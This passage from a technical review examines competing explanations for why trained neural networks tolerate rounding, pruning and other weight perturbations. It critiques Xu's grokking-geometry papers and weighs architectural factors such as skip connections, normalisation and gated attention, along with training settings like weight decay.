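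The third quantity, the *invariance measure*, is the share of δ's length that lies outside the execution manifold. If B is the matrix whose columns are the K directions, then

ρ = ‖δ − BBᵀδ‖ / ‖δ‖

A value of 1 means that δ lies wholly outside the manifold, and 0 means that it lies wholly inside.

### Changes before generalisation

Xu counted the defect as rising once it exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs with weight decay on the four successful operations, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. These networks generalised after roughly 3,000 steps. The defect also rose first in both runs of a much slower setting, which had a third layer, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate one-twentieth as high.

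During training, the size of the change poorly predicts whether an operation will generalise. The two operations that never generalised also showed growth, to 30–50 times the early value, compared with 500–2,000 times for the successful ones. The two groups are distinct by the end of training, but their early curves overlap. Xu acknowledges that none of the geometric measurements, alone or combined, could be used to predict which operations would grok.

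The learning rate also strongly affects the defect. Across 108 runs at six learning rates, the same four operations generalised every time, but their peak defect was around 10,000 at low learning rates and 20 to 60 at high ones. If a high defect marked a fragile region, changing the learning rate would have sent equally successful networks through regions of very different fragility.

Xu also tracked the singular values of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Before grokking, the two largest singular values became almost equal, and then one became much larger than the other. In one addition run they were nearly equal at step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, one value was much larger by step 2,800, and the network generalised at step 3,100. When two singular values are almost equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding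 directions a long way, which would explain why the order of the steps matters most at that point. This is a more specific account of reorganisation than the defect alone provides. However, singular values do not show how much the network relies on the weaker directions, so the concentration of each matrix's strength in one direction is not enough to conclude that a grokked network tolerates low-rank truncation.

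### Two experiments that interfered with training

To test whether the geometry causes generalisation, Xu altered the gradient at every step from step 500, after the network had memorised the training pairs. The intervention split the gradient into a part inside the execution manifold, g∥, and a part outside it, g⊥, and used

g∥ + (1 − s)g⊥

in place of the full gradient. At s = 0.75, which removes three quarters of the outside part, grokking came 600–800 steps late, a delay of 20–25%. At s = 1, none of 12 runs generalised.

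The intervention leaves movement along the execution manifold intact and removes all other movement, so it supports Xu's claim that generalisation requires movement outside the dominant directions. It does not support Xu's description of the result, elsewhere in the same paper, as proof that movement along the manifold is necessary. The result makes it less likely that the solution, or whatever might make it robust, lies in the dominant directions.

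The control is also limited evidence that the learned directions are special. Xu repeated the experiment with random 16-dimensional subspaces and found almost no delay at intermediate strengths. But a random subspace of that size contains only about 0.7% of the length of a typical gradient, so the control multiplied nearly the whole gradient by one constant. The Adam optimiser largely cancels such a constant because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Leaving the dominant directions unscaled changes the balance between directions, which Adam does not undo. When the intervention was at full strength, the random subspace also prevented grokking.

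In the second experiment, Xu added a perturbation along δ to the weights every 50 steps, 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step, and compared it with equally long perturbations in random directions. All 27 runs generalised at about the usual time. Xu concluded that inducing a defect is not enough to cause grokking. The question is unsettled even within Xu's own work, since *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) cites a companion study in which amplifying the same order-dependence made grokking 32–60% faster.

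The kicks are the closest thing to a perturbation test in the single-task paper. They provide little evidence about tolerance because training continued between kicks and could repair the damage, and because Xu recorded when the networks generalised rather than how far the loss rose after each kick. Gradients are also small after memorisation, so even 500 gradient steps may cover only a short distance.

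### The step from geometry to robustness

Xu argues that networks are robust after grokking because curvature then lies in directions that the optimiser does not travel, so a disturbance along the directions it does travel should do little harm. Xu also argues that networks should be more sensitive before grokking, when the weights sit in a region with a high defect and very uneven curvature. The argument rests entirely on geometric measurements, since no experiment in the paper or its appendix compresses or perturbs a finished network and measures its loss or accuracy.

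The invariance measure cannot support the claim that grokking reorganises the geometry, because Xu reports a value of about 1 in every condition, including the runs that only memorised. For the same reason, invariance cannot explain any difference in robustness between grokked networks and those that only memorised.

A value near 1 is also unsurprising. A random vector in 290,000 dimensions has only about √(24/290,000), or 0.9%, of its length inside a given 24-dimensional subspace, so its invariance measure is about 0.99996. For the measure to fall to 0.9, the subspace would have to hold about 44% of δ's length, 48 times the share expected by chance.

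Xu made the informative comparison, between the execution manifold and a random subspace of the same size. The execution manifold held 1.8 to 2.9 times more of δ. On this measure, the directions the optimiser travels are slightly more curved than average, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. In Xu's earlier experiments, on attention-only transformers that added up marked numbers in a sequence, the ratio fell from about 10 early in training to 2 at the end, but stayed above 1.

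| Share of δ's length inside the 24 directions | Relative to chance | Invariance measure ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1 | 0.99996 |
| 1.6% | 1.8 | 0.9999 |
| 2.6% | 2.9 | 0.9997 |
| 9.1% | 10 | 0.996 |
| 44% | 48 | 0.90 |

One result in the single-task paper would fit the claim better, because it would show a change in geometry that coincides with grokking. Xu reports that, for three other ways of constructing the subspace, the ratio is above 1 during memorisation and drops below 1 after grokking. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's preceding result, in which a subspace built from the singular directions of the weight matrices holds more than 90% of δ after grokking, at least 180 times the share expected by chance. Whether curvature lies inside or outside "the learned subspace" seems to depend on how one constructs the subspace.

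Even if the dominant directions did become flat, the benefit for compression would be tiny. The rise in loss depends on the squared length of the noise, and random noise has only 0.008% of its squared length (0.9% of its length) inside the 24 directions. The rest lies outside, where Xu places the curvature. By the trace formula, removing all curvature from 24 directions of average curvature would reduce the expected damage by 0.008%. Flattening these directions would not protect against worst-case noise either, since that noise would point along the steepest direction wherever it lay. Flatness within the subspace could matter only for an error that lay mostly inside it, and Xu gives no reason why rounding or pruning should produce one.

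The second part of the argument, that curvature becomes more even after grokking, has a similar gap, because tolerance depends on the amount of curvature as well as its distribution. If training changes the curvatures in four directions from 100, 0, 0 and 0 to 25 each, the largest eigenvalue falls to a quarter of its value and worst-case tolerance improves. But the trace is still 100, so random noise does as much harm on average as before.

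Xu's multi-task experiments do include the defect of finished networks and some Hessian measurements, but neither ranks the networks as the argument predicts. The final defect was 82–144 in networks that grokked with a weight decay of 1, and close to zero in those that grokked with 0.1. Networks without weight decay never generalised, yet their final defect was only 0–52. If a low defect meant a robust solution, these memorising networks would be more robust than the ones that grokked with a weight decay of 1.

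Xu estimated the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue at points during training. It averaged −63 with a weight decay of 1, −36 with 0.5, −17 with 0.1, and −50 with none. The networks trained without weight decay never generalised, yet they had almost as much negative curvature as those that generalised fastest. Xu infers that weight decay is needed to push networks out of the memorising solution. The damage from noise, however, depends on the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue, which Xu did not report. Along a direction of negative curvature the loss bends downwards, so a displacement there may even lower it.

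### Compressing networks that had grokked

Xu did compress grokked networks, in the multi-task paper of the same month. The networks had two layers and 303,000 to 315,000 weights. Some learned two operations at once, addition and multiplication, and others learned a² + b² as well. At a weight decay of 1, the two-operation networks generalised after about 13,000 steps.

Xu first tested how much of the training path is needed to rebuild the final network. Xu started from the initial weights and added back the total movement, but only along the top k directions of the path. In networks trained on two operations, 5 to 10 directions brought both tasks above 90% accuracy, depending on weight decay and seed. Networks trained on three operations needed 3 to 8. Networks with higher weight decay generally needed fewer directions, though not always.

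This result describes the path the weights take during training and does not provide a smaller network. Each direction is a list of about 300,000 numbers, so storing five of them takes more memory than storing the network itself. Finding the directions also requires copies of the network saved throughout training, so an engineer can't find them from the final weights alone.

The paper's text describes a jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy at a threshold number of directions, but its detailed results are more gradual. With three operations and a weight decay of 1, a single direction gave 20% accuracy on addition and 48% on a² + b², where chance is about 1%. Adding a second direction lowered both to below 8%, and adding a third raised them to 74% and 95%. In a two-operation network with a weight decay of 0.1, accuracy on addition climbed steadily from 64% with five directions to 91% with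 nine. These networks can therefore keep part of their accuracy after losing part of their weight movement, depending on which directions are removed.

Three further tests used only the initial and final weights, and in these the networks did collapse. In the truncation test, Xu took the change in each matrix since initialisation and kept the strongest 64 of its 128 singular directions. In the pruning test, Xu kept only the largest half of the individual weight changes. In the last test, Xu multiplied all the changes by 0.95 or 1.05. The table compares these tests with two of the rebuilt networks, both from a run with a weight decay of 1. The sizes in the middle column are estimates from the reported share of squared length or variance.

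| Change to a two-operation network | Approximate size, relative to the total movement | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 128 singular directions kept | not reported | 0.8–1.1% |
| Largest 50% of weight changes kept | 8% | chance |
| All weight changes scaled by 0.95 or 1.05 | 5% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Top 5 path directions kept | 8% | 68% (addition), 84% (multiplication) |
| Top 7 path directions kept | 4% | 96% (addition), 98% (multiplication) |

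Errors of about 8% preserved most of the accuracy in one case and none in another, so the direction of the error mattered far more than its length. With pruning, accuracy began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the changes.

In the scaling test, a disturbance inside the learned subspace reduced accuracy to chance, whereas Xu's argument implies that such disturbances should do little harm. The test multiplied the total movement by 0.95, which moves the weights a short way back along the line from start to finish, and that line lies in the subspace that the path spans. The comparison is not exact, because the single-task paper builds its subspace from attention weights alone and the scaling test moved every weight. The scaling test is still the only test in either paper of a finished network's tolerance along the learned directions.

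Xu's conclusion from these results is nearly the opposite of the single-task paper's. Xu writes that grokked solutions are spread across all the weights at full rank with no redundancy, unlike ordinary networks, which usually survive truncation and pruning. Where the paper does speak of robustness, it means that training can reach a general solution by several routes. The resulting network can still be fragile. The evidence for the several routes is one run in which removing 10–25% of the outside gradient prevented grokking while removing 50% only delayed it.

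### Why the compression tests do not settle the matter

The three failed tests also differ from ordinary compression, because they alter the *change from initialisation* rather than the weights themselves. With strong weight decay the difference is large. At the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues also used, only about two millionths of a weight's initial value remains after 13,000 steps, apart from anything the gradients have put back. Altering the change therefore brings back starting weights that training had almost entirely removed.

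The scaling test shows this most simply. Adding 95% of the change to the initial weights gives

θ(0) + 0.95 × (θ_final − θ(0)) = 0.95 × θ_final + 0.05 × θ(0)

which shrinks the finished network by 5% and mixes in 5% of a random one. In Xu's pruning test, a "pruned" weight returns to its random initial value instead of going to zero. If the finished weight is close to zero, ordinary pruning would hardly affect it, while Xu's version would restore the random value.

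For truncation the problem is worse, because even a matrix of very low rank would appear to have high rank in this test. Suppose a finished 128 by 128 matrix had only ten singular directions. Subtracting a random initial matrix from it gives a difference with 128 directions, most of them inherited from the random matrix. Keeping the strongest 64 and adding the initial matrix back produces the finished matrix plus the weaker half of the random one, which carries about a tenth of the random matrix's squared size. The failure at 64 directions therefore does not show that the finished matrices need full rank, and Nanda and colleagues closely rebuilt a grokked network's output matrix from only ten directions.

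Even so, the collapse under a 5% change is surprising. Because these networks normalise their signals before each block, a uniform change of scale alone should mostly preserve the ranking of the outputs. The added share of random weights may have caused the damage, or the test may contain an error. Others can check both possibilities using the code Xu has published.

A larger obstacle is that Xu reports these tests only for networks that had grokked. Showing that grokking makes a network more tolerant would require compressing the same network before and after it generalised, or compressing a memorising network for comparison. A grokked network that fails under a 5% change could be either more or less tolerant than a memorising one, and nothing in either paper shows which. Other researchers have measured compression during grokking, but Xu does not draw on that work in this argument.

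Together, Xu's two papers support the claims that the geometry around the training path changes before a network generalises, and that movement outside the path's dominant directions is necessary for generalisation. They do not show that this change makes the finished network more tolerant of compression. The limited direct evidence they contain suggests that the network is fragile, though the tests probably exaggerate its fragility.

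### Whether geometry is an alternative to weight decay

Xu contrasts two explanations of robustness, geometric reorganisation and regularisation, but in these experiments weight decay, a form of regularisation, largely controls the reorganisation. All 12 single-task runs on the four successful operations generalised with a weight decay of 1. Only one of the 12 matching runs without weight decay generalised, at step 41,700. In the multi-task runs, lowering weight decay from 1 to 0.1 delayed grokking from about 13,000 steps to 98,000. Xu calls weight decay the additional ingredient that curvature growth lacks.

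*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) supports this with a finer intervention, changing weight decay for only 500 steps at a time, in ten doses, on three tasks. These pulses shifted the time of generalisation in an orderly way, even though they came well before accuracy on unseen data began to rise. The overall size of the weights was nearly constant at that stage, so weight decay influenced which solution training would reach before it visibly shrank the network. If the reorganisation before grokking is itself a response to weight decay, any tolerance that followed from it would be evidence for both explanations.

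Architecture affects the geometry too. In Xu's first experiments, the path of the attention-only networks collapsed into three or four dimensions, but this clear collapse disappeared when the usual feed-forward layers were added between attention layers. The single-task networks had feed-forward layers and still moved mostly along one direction, so the effect may depend on the task or the method of measurement.

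Xu has not extended the robustness claim to larger models either. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, tracked two language models, with 51 million and 124 million weights, and found that two or three directions stood out from the noise in each window of ten successive updates. Ten updates can span at most ten directions, so the updates are less concentrated than comparing two or three directions with millions of weights suggests. The finding describes how the weights changed during training, and the models' robustness would have to be measured separately.

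Six of the 36 single-task runs had a weight decay of 1 and never generalised, because their operations were too hard. They can be compared with the 12 runs that had the same weight decay and did generalise. If the change in geometry at grokking produces tolerance, the six should survive rounding less well than the 12. If weight decay produces tolerance directly, the two groups should be about equally tolerant, and both should do better than the runs without weight decay. The comparison would be imperfect because the operations differ between the groups, but it would test the claim on networks that Xu has already shown how to train.

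## The architectural explanation: redundancy, skip connections, normalisation and attention

Xu varied the task and the training settings far more than the network's design, so those experiments cannot show how much tolerance the design itself provides. According to the architectural explanation, it provides a great deal, because the way a network connects its units, layers and attention heads limits how far an error in the weights can spread, wherever in the loss landscape training ends. Researchers can test this by damaging two differently built networks in the same way, although different designs also tend to train differently.

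### Averaging over many inputs

A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If weight i has an error δᵢ, the sum changes by δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ. Suppose the errors are independent with mean zero and variance s², and every input has size x. The variances of the n terms then add up to ns²x², so

typical error in y = s × x × √n

The error grows with n, but y may grow faster. If all the terms have the same sign and all the weights have size w, y is nwx and the relative error is (s/w)/√n. An error of 10% on each of 2,500 weights then changes the sum by only about 0.2%. If the signs of the terms are random, the terms mostly cancel, and y is only about wx√n. The relative error is then s/w, or 10%, however many inputs there are. Extra inputs therefore help only when the terms mostly have the same sign, which means the inputs are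 redundant.

If n terms have the same sign and similar size, randomly deleting each weight with probability p shrinks their sum to about 1 − p of its original value, with a relative variation of √(p/((1 − p)n)). Deleting 70% of 2,304 weights, for example, leaves about 30% of the sum, and that remainder varies by about 3%. Most of the damage is a uniform loss of scale, which later layers can sometimes undo.

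In an early measurement of this kind of damage, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, set randomly chosen weights to zero in one layer of AlexNet at a time, without retraining. AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three dense layers, which connect every input to every unit. Undamaged, it had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. Removing over 70% of the weights from any single layer after the second reduced its performance by less than 30%, but the same damage to the first layer left it almost at chance.

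Dividing each layer's weights by its number of units gives the number of inputs over which a unit can average:

| AlexNet layer | Incoming weights per unit | Top-five accuracy with half the weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 363 | 26.9% |
| Second convolutional | 1,200 | 60.7% |
| Third to fifth convolutional | 1,728 to 2,304 | at least 70.8% |

Layers with more inputs per unit were more tolerant, as averaging predicts. But the formula gives a random variation of only about 5% in the first layer and 2% in the third, too small a difference to explain the collapse. The terms in the first layer probably differ in sign. Filters there typically detect edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other, and random deletion upsets that balance. Cheney and colleagues suggest that the first layer, which receives only pixels, may lack the redundant inputs that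 later layers have.

Two of their other tests show how much the averaging depends on its assumptions. Deleting whole units did more harm than deleting the same share of scattered weights in nearly every comparison, as expected when the errors within a unit are no longer independent. They also added noise with the same spread as the layer's own weights. If the terms had random signs, this noise would be as large as the signal in each unit, yet accuracy fell by less than 6% when they added it to any single layer after the second. Either the trained weights must produce terms whose signs agree far more than chance would predict, or later units must average the errors away. Width makes this possible, though training still has to find weights that use it.

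### Skip connections

In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In a residual network, a skip connection adds each block's input to its output:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

For two blocks, this expands to y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). The signal can pass through both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

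*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested this on small images in ten classes by deleting one layer at a time from a 15-layer plain network and one block at a time from a 54-block residual network. Deleting any layer reduced the plain network's accuracy to chance. In the residual network, only deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image caused a noticeable loss. The residual network showed this tolerance even though neither network was trained with layers missing. The comparison somewhat favours the residual network, because one layer in 15 is a larger share of the computation than one block in 54.

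Veit and colleagues found that the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly after they deleted ten of its 54 blocks, which leaves only about 0.1% of the paths. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the number of paths that survive. They also found that most of the gradient during training flowed through paths only 10 to 34 layers long, or about 5 to 17 blocks. Short paths are more likely to avoid the deleted blocks. About a third of the paths that pass through exactly five blocks survive the deletion.

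Transformers have skip connections too. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models without retraining them. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and deeper models held up better. This tolerance does not require attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports that about half the layers of Mamba, a language model with skip connections but no attention, could be removed with little loss on one narrow task. The same was true of GPT-2 Small, a transformer. In Mamba, however, layers 0 and 39 were crucial to the task.

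More recent work shows that the position of the skipped layers matters as much as their number. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) covers LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes. With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems if the selection method avoided neighbouring layers, but only 40% if it could choose consecutive ones. On a coding test, the figures were 60% and 8%. Skipping eight layers leaves the same number of paths wherever the layers are, so the number of paths cannot explain the difference. Skipping six to eight layers at random or at regular intervals also reduced accuracy considerably, so the choice of layers mattered even without long gaps.

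Which layers are expendable also depends on the measure. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) proposes removing layers that neither enlarge nor shrink the relative error passing through them. In the language model LLaMA-2, this selected eight middle layers (7 to 14), whereas an older measure, based on how little a layer changes its input, selected eight from layers 21 to 29. Removing the middle layers preserved general language prediction better, while removing the deep layers seemed to preserve performance on specific tasks better. In Mistral, a model of similar design, the new measure also favoured removing deep layers. Skip connections make it possible to bypass any layer, but which layers a network can spare depends on what it has learned.

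### Normalisation

Most language models normalise the signal before each layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry of a vector x by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies it by a learned scale λᵢ:

output i = λᵢ × xᵢ / √(average of all xⱼ²)

If damage multiplies every entry of x by the same factor, the division cancels that factor. Random deletion that shrinks all the sums in a layer to 30% of their original size would therefore do much less harm if a normalisation layer followed directly.

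Normalisation protects less against rounding than this suggests. If a layer's weights feed straight into a normalisation layer, multiplying them by ten doesn't change the network's output and divides the loss curvature by a hundred. But the rounding grid also becomes ten times as coarse, which multiplies the error variance by a hundred, so the expected rise in loss stays the same.

Normalisation can also spread an error from one entry to all the others. Suppose a vector has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 30. The root mean square is about 3.2, so normalisation reduces the 99 smaller entries to about 0.32. If an error raises the large entry by 10%, the other entries each shrink by a further 8%.

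Trained networks appear to use large entries in this way, to control the scale of the rest. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that, in models with a persistent outlier dimension, the learned scale λ for that dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1. The outlier therefore affects the other entries through the division but contributes almost nothing itself. The researchers then trained language models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens, and in one version replaced normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately. This reduced the largest activation (a signal passing between layers) from about 6,000 to 73, but it also made training unstable at the usual learning rate and raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. When they kept normalisation and capped activations at 100, training failed.

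These results suggest that normalisation partly causes outliers, and that removing them requires replacing what they do. Normalisation makes a network more tolerant of errors in overall scale, but it may also encourage the outliers that make rounding coarser.

### How attention heads that do nothing create outliers

An attention head computes a score for every token, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares, and a skip connection adds this output to the running signal. Sometimes a head has nothing useful to add, but the softmax cannot turn off its output by setting every share to zero.

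Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that heads solve this problem in a way that produces outliers:

1. The head gives nearly all its share to an uninformative token, such as a full stop or a sentence separator, whose value vector training has made very small. The output is then close to zero.
2. Such a concentrated share requires a large gap in the scores. With 128 tokens, putting 99.9% on one of them takes a score about 11.8 higher than each of the others. For 99.99% the gap is about 14.1.
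3. Normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the attention layer, so the layer before must produce very large values for the gap to survive.
4. The other shares never reach exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing for a larger gap, and the outliers tend to grow as training continues.

In BERT, over 97% of the recorded outliers lay at separators, full stops and commas. In a vision transformer, most lay on uninformative patches such as the background.

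They then tried two changes to the design. *Clipped softmax* stretches the shares slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a share can be exactly zero. *Gated attention* multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the network can switch a head off directly. In BERT the gates add less than 0.009% to the model's size.

### What changing the design did to rounding error

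Bondarenko and colleagues trained each design from scratch and then rounded almost all weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives the score before and after rounding, and lower perplexity is better. OPT is a family of language models.

| Model and score | Ordinary attention | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
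| OPT, 125 million weights, perplexity | 15.84 → 21.18 | 16.29 → 37.20 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights, perplexity | 12.13 → 990 | not reported | 12.21 → 29.95 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 80.8% → 69.2% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 81.0% → 79.8% |

This is the best evidence for the architectural explanation, because gating, a very small design change, made an otherwise ruinous perturbation almost harmless in three of the four models. In the largest model, gating greatly reduced the damage, but perplexity still more than doubled.

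Clipped softmax made the smaller OPT model worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The largest activation had fallen from 340 to 63, but rare extreme values had come to dominate the distribution more, so a smaller maximum does not guarantee easier rounding. The degree of clipping also mattered. BERT's perplexity after rounding was 636 when the model could set only attention shares below about 0.3% to zero, and 4.55 when the threshold was about 3%.

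The tests go beyond weight perturbation because they also round the activations, where the outliers mainly occur. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), rounding cut the accuracy of DINOv2, an image model, from 83.3% to 19.2% when all tokens shared one rounding grid. Giving the outlier tokens separate grids raised it to 76.6% without changing the design or training. An attention design that produces outliers therefore makes a network fragile under one rounding method and much less fragile under another.

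Gating also shrinks outliers in larger models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared gates at several positions in models with 15 billion weights. A gate on each head's output cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate on the value vectors reduced activations almost as much, to 125, but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports concentrated attention without very large activations. A head therefore doesn't need outliers as large as those Bondarenko and colleagues saw in order to do nothing, which weakens the claim that the softmax forces such outliers.

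Providing a place for unused attention can make a model more sensitive to rounding. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) compares several designs under 8-bit rounding. On BERT and OPT, a gate controlled by the value vectors gave the smallest rise in perplexity, but adding spare "register" tokens, which can absorb attention, gave a larger rise than in the ordinary models.

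The published gains are smaller at 4 bits. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested models with 24.6 billion weights, all of which already had gated attention. When they rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, the basic version's average score over 11 benchmarks fell by 1.8 points. Adding a gate after each normalisation layer reduced the fall to 1.4 points, but about nine tenths of that advantage came from a single benchmark, a set of multilingual mathematics problems. A third version used a learned scaling before normalisation to move the outliers out of the activations. This halved its largest activation, but its average score still fell by 3.2 points, so moving the outliers evidently does not remove the need for them.

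The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists further limits: developers must retrain a finished model to add gates, and researchers lack standard tests for comparing gates.

### Restrictions that architecture places on training

A design can also restrict where training goes. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, study sets of weights that training can never leave once it is inside them, whatever the data or the loss function. Their simplest example is a network with two units:

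F(x) = a₁ exp(w₁x) + a₂ exp(w₂x)

If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, both units have the same gradient at every step, so they stay identical throughout training. The network then behaves like one unit with an output weight of 2a₁. The set of all such weights is a *structural invariant manifold*. It depends only on the architecture, whereas Xu's execution manifold summarises the path of one training run.

They prove that symmetries of the architecture, such as the freedom to swap two units, create manifolds of this kind in deep networks, and that a broad class of two-layer networks has no others. Models that are linear in their weights generally have none except the whole space. On the smaller manifolds, groups of units duplicate one another, so a wide network computes a function that a narrower one could also compute.

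Duplicate units are a form of redundancy, which connects the theorem to averaging. If four identical units replace one, each has a quarter of the original output weight. When rounding error is proportional to the size of the weights, the four independent errors add up to half of the single unit's error. Duplication does not protect against noise of a fixed size on every weight, because four units then double the total error.

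The theorem does not by itself explain tolerance. It applies only to networks that start exactly on the manifold, and random initial weights almost never do. Other researchers have seen units align during training, but the theorem does not prove that they must. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and smooth activation functions. Even when the manifold confines training, the loss around it may not be flat. Zhao and colleagues write that the data, the loss function and the initial weights also strongly influence where training ends.

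### The same architecture can be tolerant or fragile

The gated networks provide the main objection to the architectural explanation. Bondarenko and colleagues varied only how far the gates were open at the start of training. When the gates started almost fully open, the trained networks had strong outliers and did badly after rounding, much like networks without gates. When the gates started almost closed, the outliers were small, but the networks performed poorly even before rounding. The design was the same throughout, so the starting values decided whether training used the gates. Training settings such as weight decay can also change the outliers in a fixed design.

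Cheney and colleagues likewise attribute the tolerance of AlexNet's most tolerant layers to training. Deleting 80% of the weights in the first two dense layers reduced performance by less than 5%, but those layers had been trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Their large number of inputs may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Networks that change their wiring as they learn allow a more direct comparison. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, trained image classifiers with three layers of 1,000 units each, using only 1% of the possible connections into those layers. After every pass through the data, they replaced the weakest connections with the same number of new ones. One version placed the new connections at random, and the other where a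 link was likely given the existing wiring. The two versions reached nearly the same final accuracy on four datasets of small images.

The networks with random regrowth survived deletion of their smallest weights better than those with guided regrowth on all four datasets, in some cases losing about 80% of their connections with only a small drop in accuracy. Sulyok and colleagues attribute this to random regrowth producing more medium and fairly large weights, so more of the important connections remained after the smallest were deleted. Under random deletion, the networks with guided regrowth did slightly better on three datasets. It is unclear which version resists random noise better, because they report an advantage for guided regrowth in their results section but for random regrowth in their discussion.

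Both kinds of network fell to their lowest accuracy once the largest few per cent of their weights were deleted, and noise also reduced accuracy quickly. Each unit in these layers has only about eight to ten inputs, so it can average out little of the error. This fits the architectural explanation, although AlexNet, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs per unit, differs in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Architecture and training are also hard to separate in this study, because the training rule determines which units are connected.

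Defenders of the architectural explanation can reply that the design sets the range of possible outcomes and training determines which one occurs. For some mechanisms, the limits are arithmetic. A unit with ten inputs cannot average over a thousand, a plain network has no path around a missing layer, and an ordinary softmax cannot assign an attention weight of exactly zero. A gate adds an option that training may or may not use.

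The reply is reasonable, but it means that two networks of the same design can differ in tolerance for reasons the design does not explain. If architecture sets the range of tolerance, training each design under many different settings should give clearly different ranges for different designs. These studies barely test that prediction, because most of the experiments compare designs at one chosen setting each. Bondarenko and colleagues did vary a setting, and their gated networks ranged from close to full accuracy after rounding to about as poor as ordinary networks, so the two ranges overlap.

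## The explanation from regularisation and optimiser settings

Two networks of the same design can differ widely in tolerance, so some of the difference must come from training. Weight decay could make weights easier to round by keeping them similar in size. It could also leave the weight matrices with few strong singular directions, which low-rank truncation would preserve. Adding noise during training could lead a network to solutions that withstand noise. The best way to test these ideas is to fix the architecture and change only the training.

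### Varying the training settings of one architecture

Researchers at first linked fragility under rounding to model size. *LLM.int8()* (2022) reported that 8-bit rounding starts to fail in language models of about 6.7 billion weights, because of outliers in the activations. But OPT, with 175 billion weights, was much more sensitive to rounding than BLOOM, with 176 billion. These two models differ in architecture, data and training, so for *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained a single architecture from scratch many times under different settings.

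Their main comparisons used models with 6 billion weights, because rounding barely harmed models with 410 million. They rounded weights and activations to 8 bits without retraining, then measured the average relative fall in score across eight language tasks. Before rounding, all the variants performed about equally well except one with extreme dropout.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on the damage from 8-bit rounding |
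|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | More decay, less damage: 1.36% at 0.001 and 0.09% at 0.1 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | More dropout, more damage |
| Gradient clipping (shortening any gradient above a set length) | none, 1 | Less damage with clipping, tested at a weight decay of 0.001 |
| 16-bit number format in training | fp16, bf16 | More damage with fp16: 1.73% at a weight decay of 0.01 |

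Fp16 and bf16 use the same amount of memory, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes. Very small numbers more easily become zero in fp16, and Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the extra damage to less stable training. They trained a 52-billion-weight model with the best value of each setting. Rounding only its weights to 4 bits lowered its average score by 3.6%.

These experiments show that training settings affect tolerance, but only slightly. Even with fp16 and weak decay, 8-bit rounding lowered performance by only 1.73%, whereas it cut the scores of an OPT model with 66 billion weights by about 42% on three of the tasks. The tested settings therefore do not account for OPT's fragility, although the damage was still growing with training when the comparisons ended. Regularisation also does not always improve tolerance, since dropout is a form of regularisation and increased the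 damage from rounding. Cheney and colleagues thought dropout had helped AlexNet tolerate the deletion of weights, so the same setting may help with one kind of perturbation and hurt with another.

### Why smaller weights are not enough

The simplest account of weight decay is that smaller weights span a narrower range, so the rounding grid is finer. But the error has to be compared with the weights themselves. If R is the range of the weights, σ their standard deviation and b the number of bits, the variance of the rounding error relative to that of the weights is

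relative squared error = (R/σ)² / (12 × (2ᵇ − 1)²)

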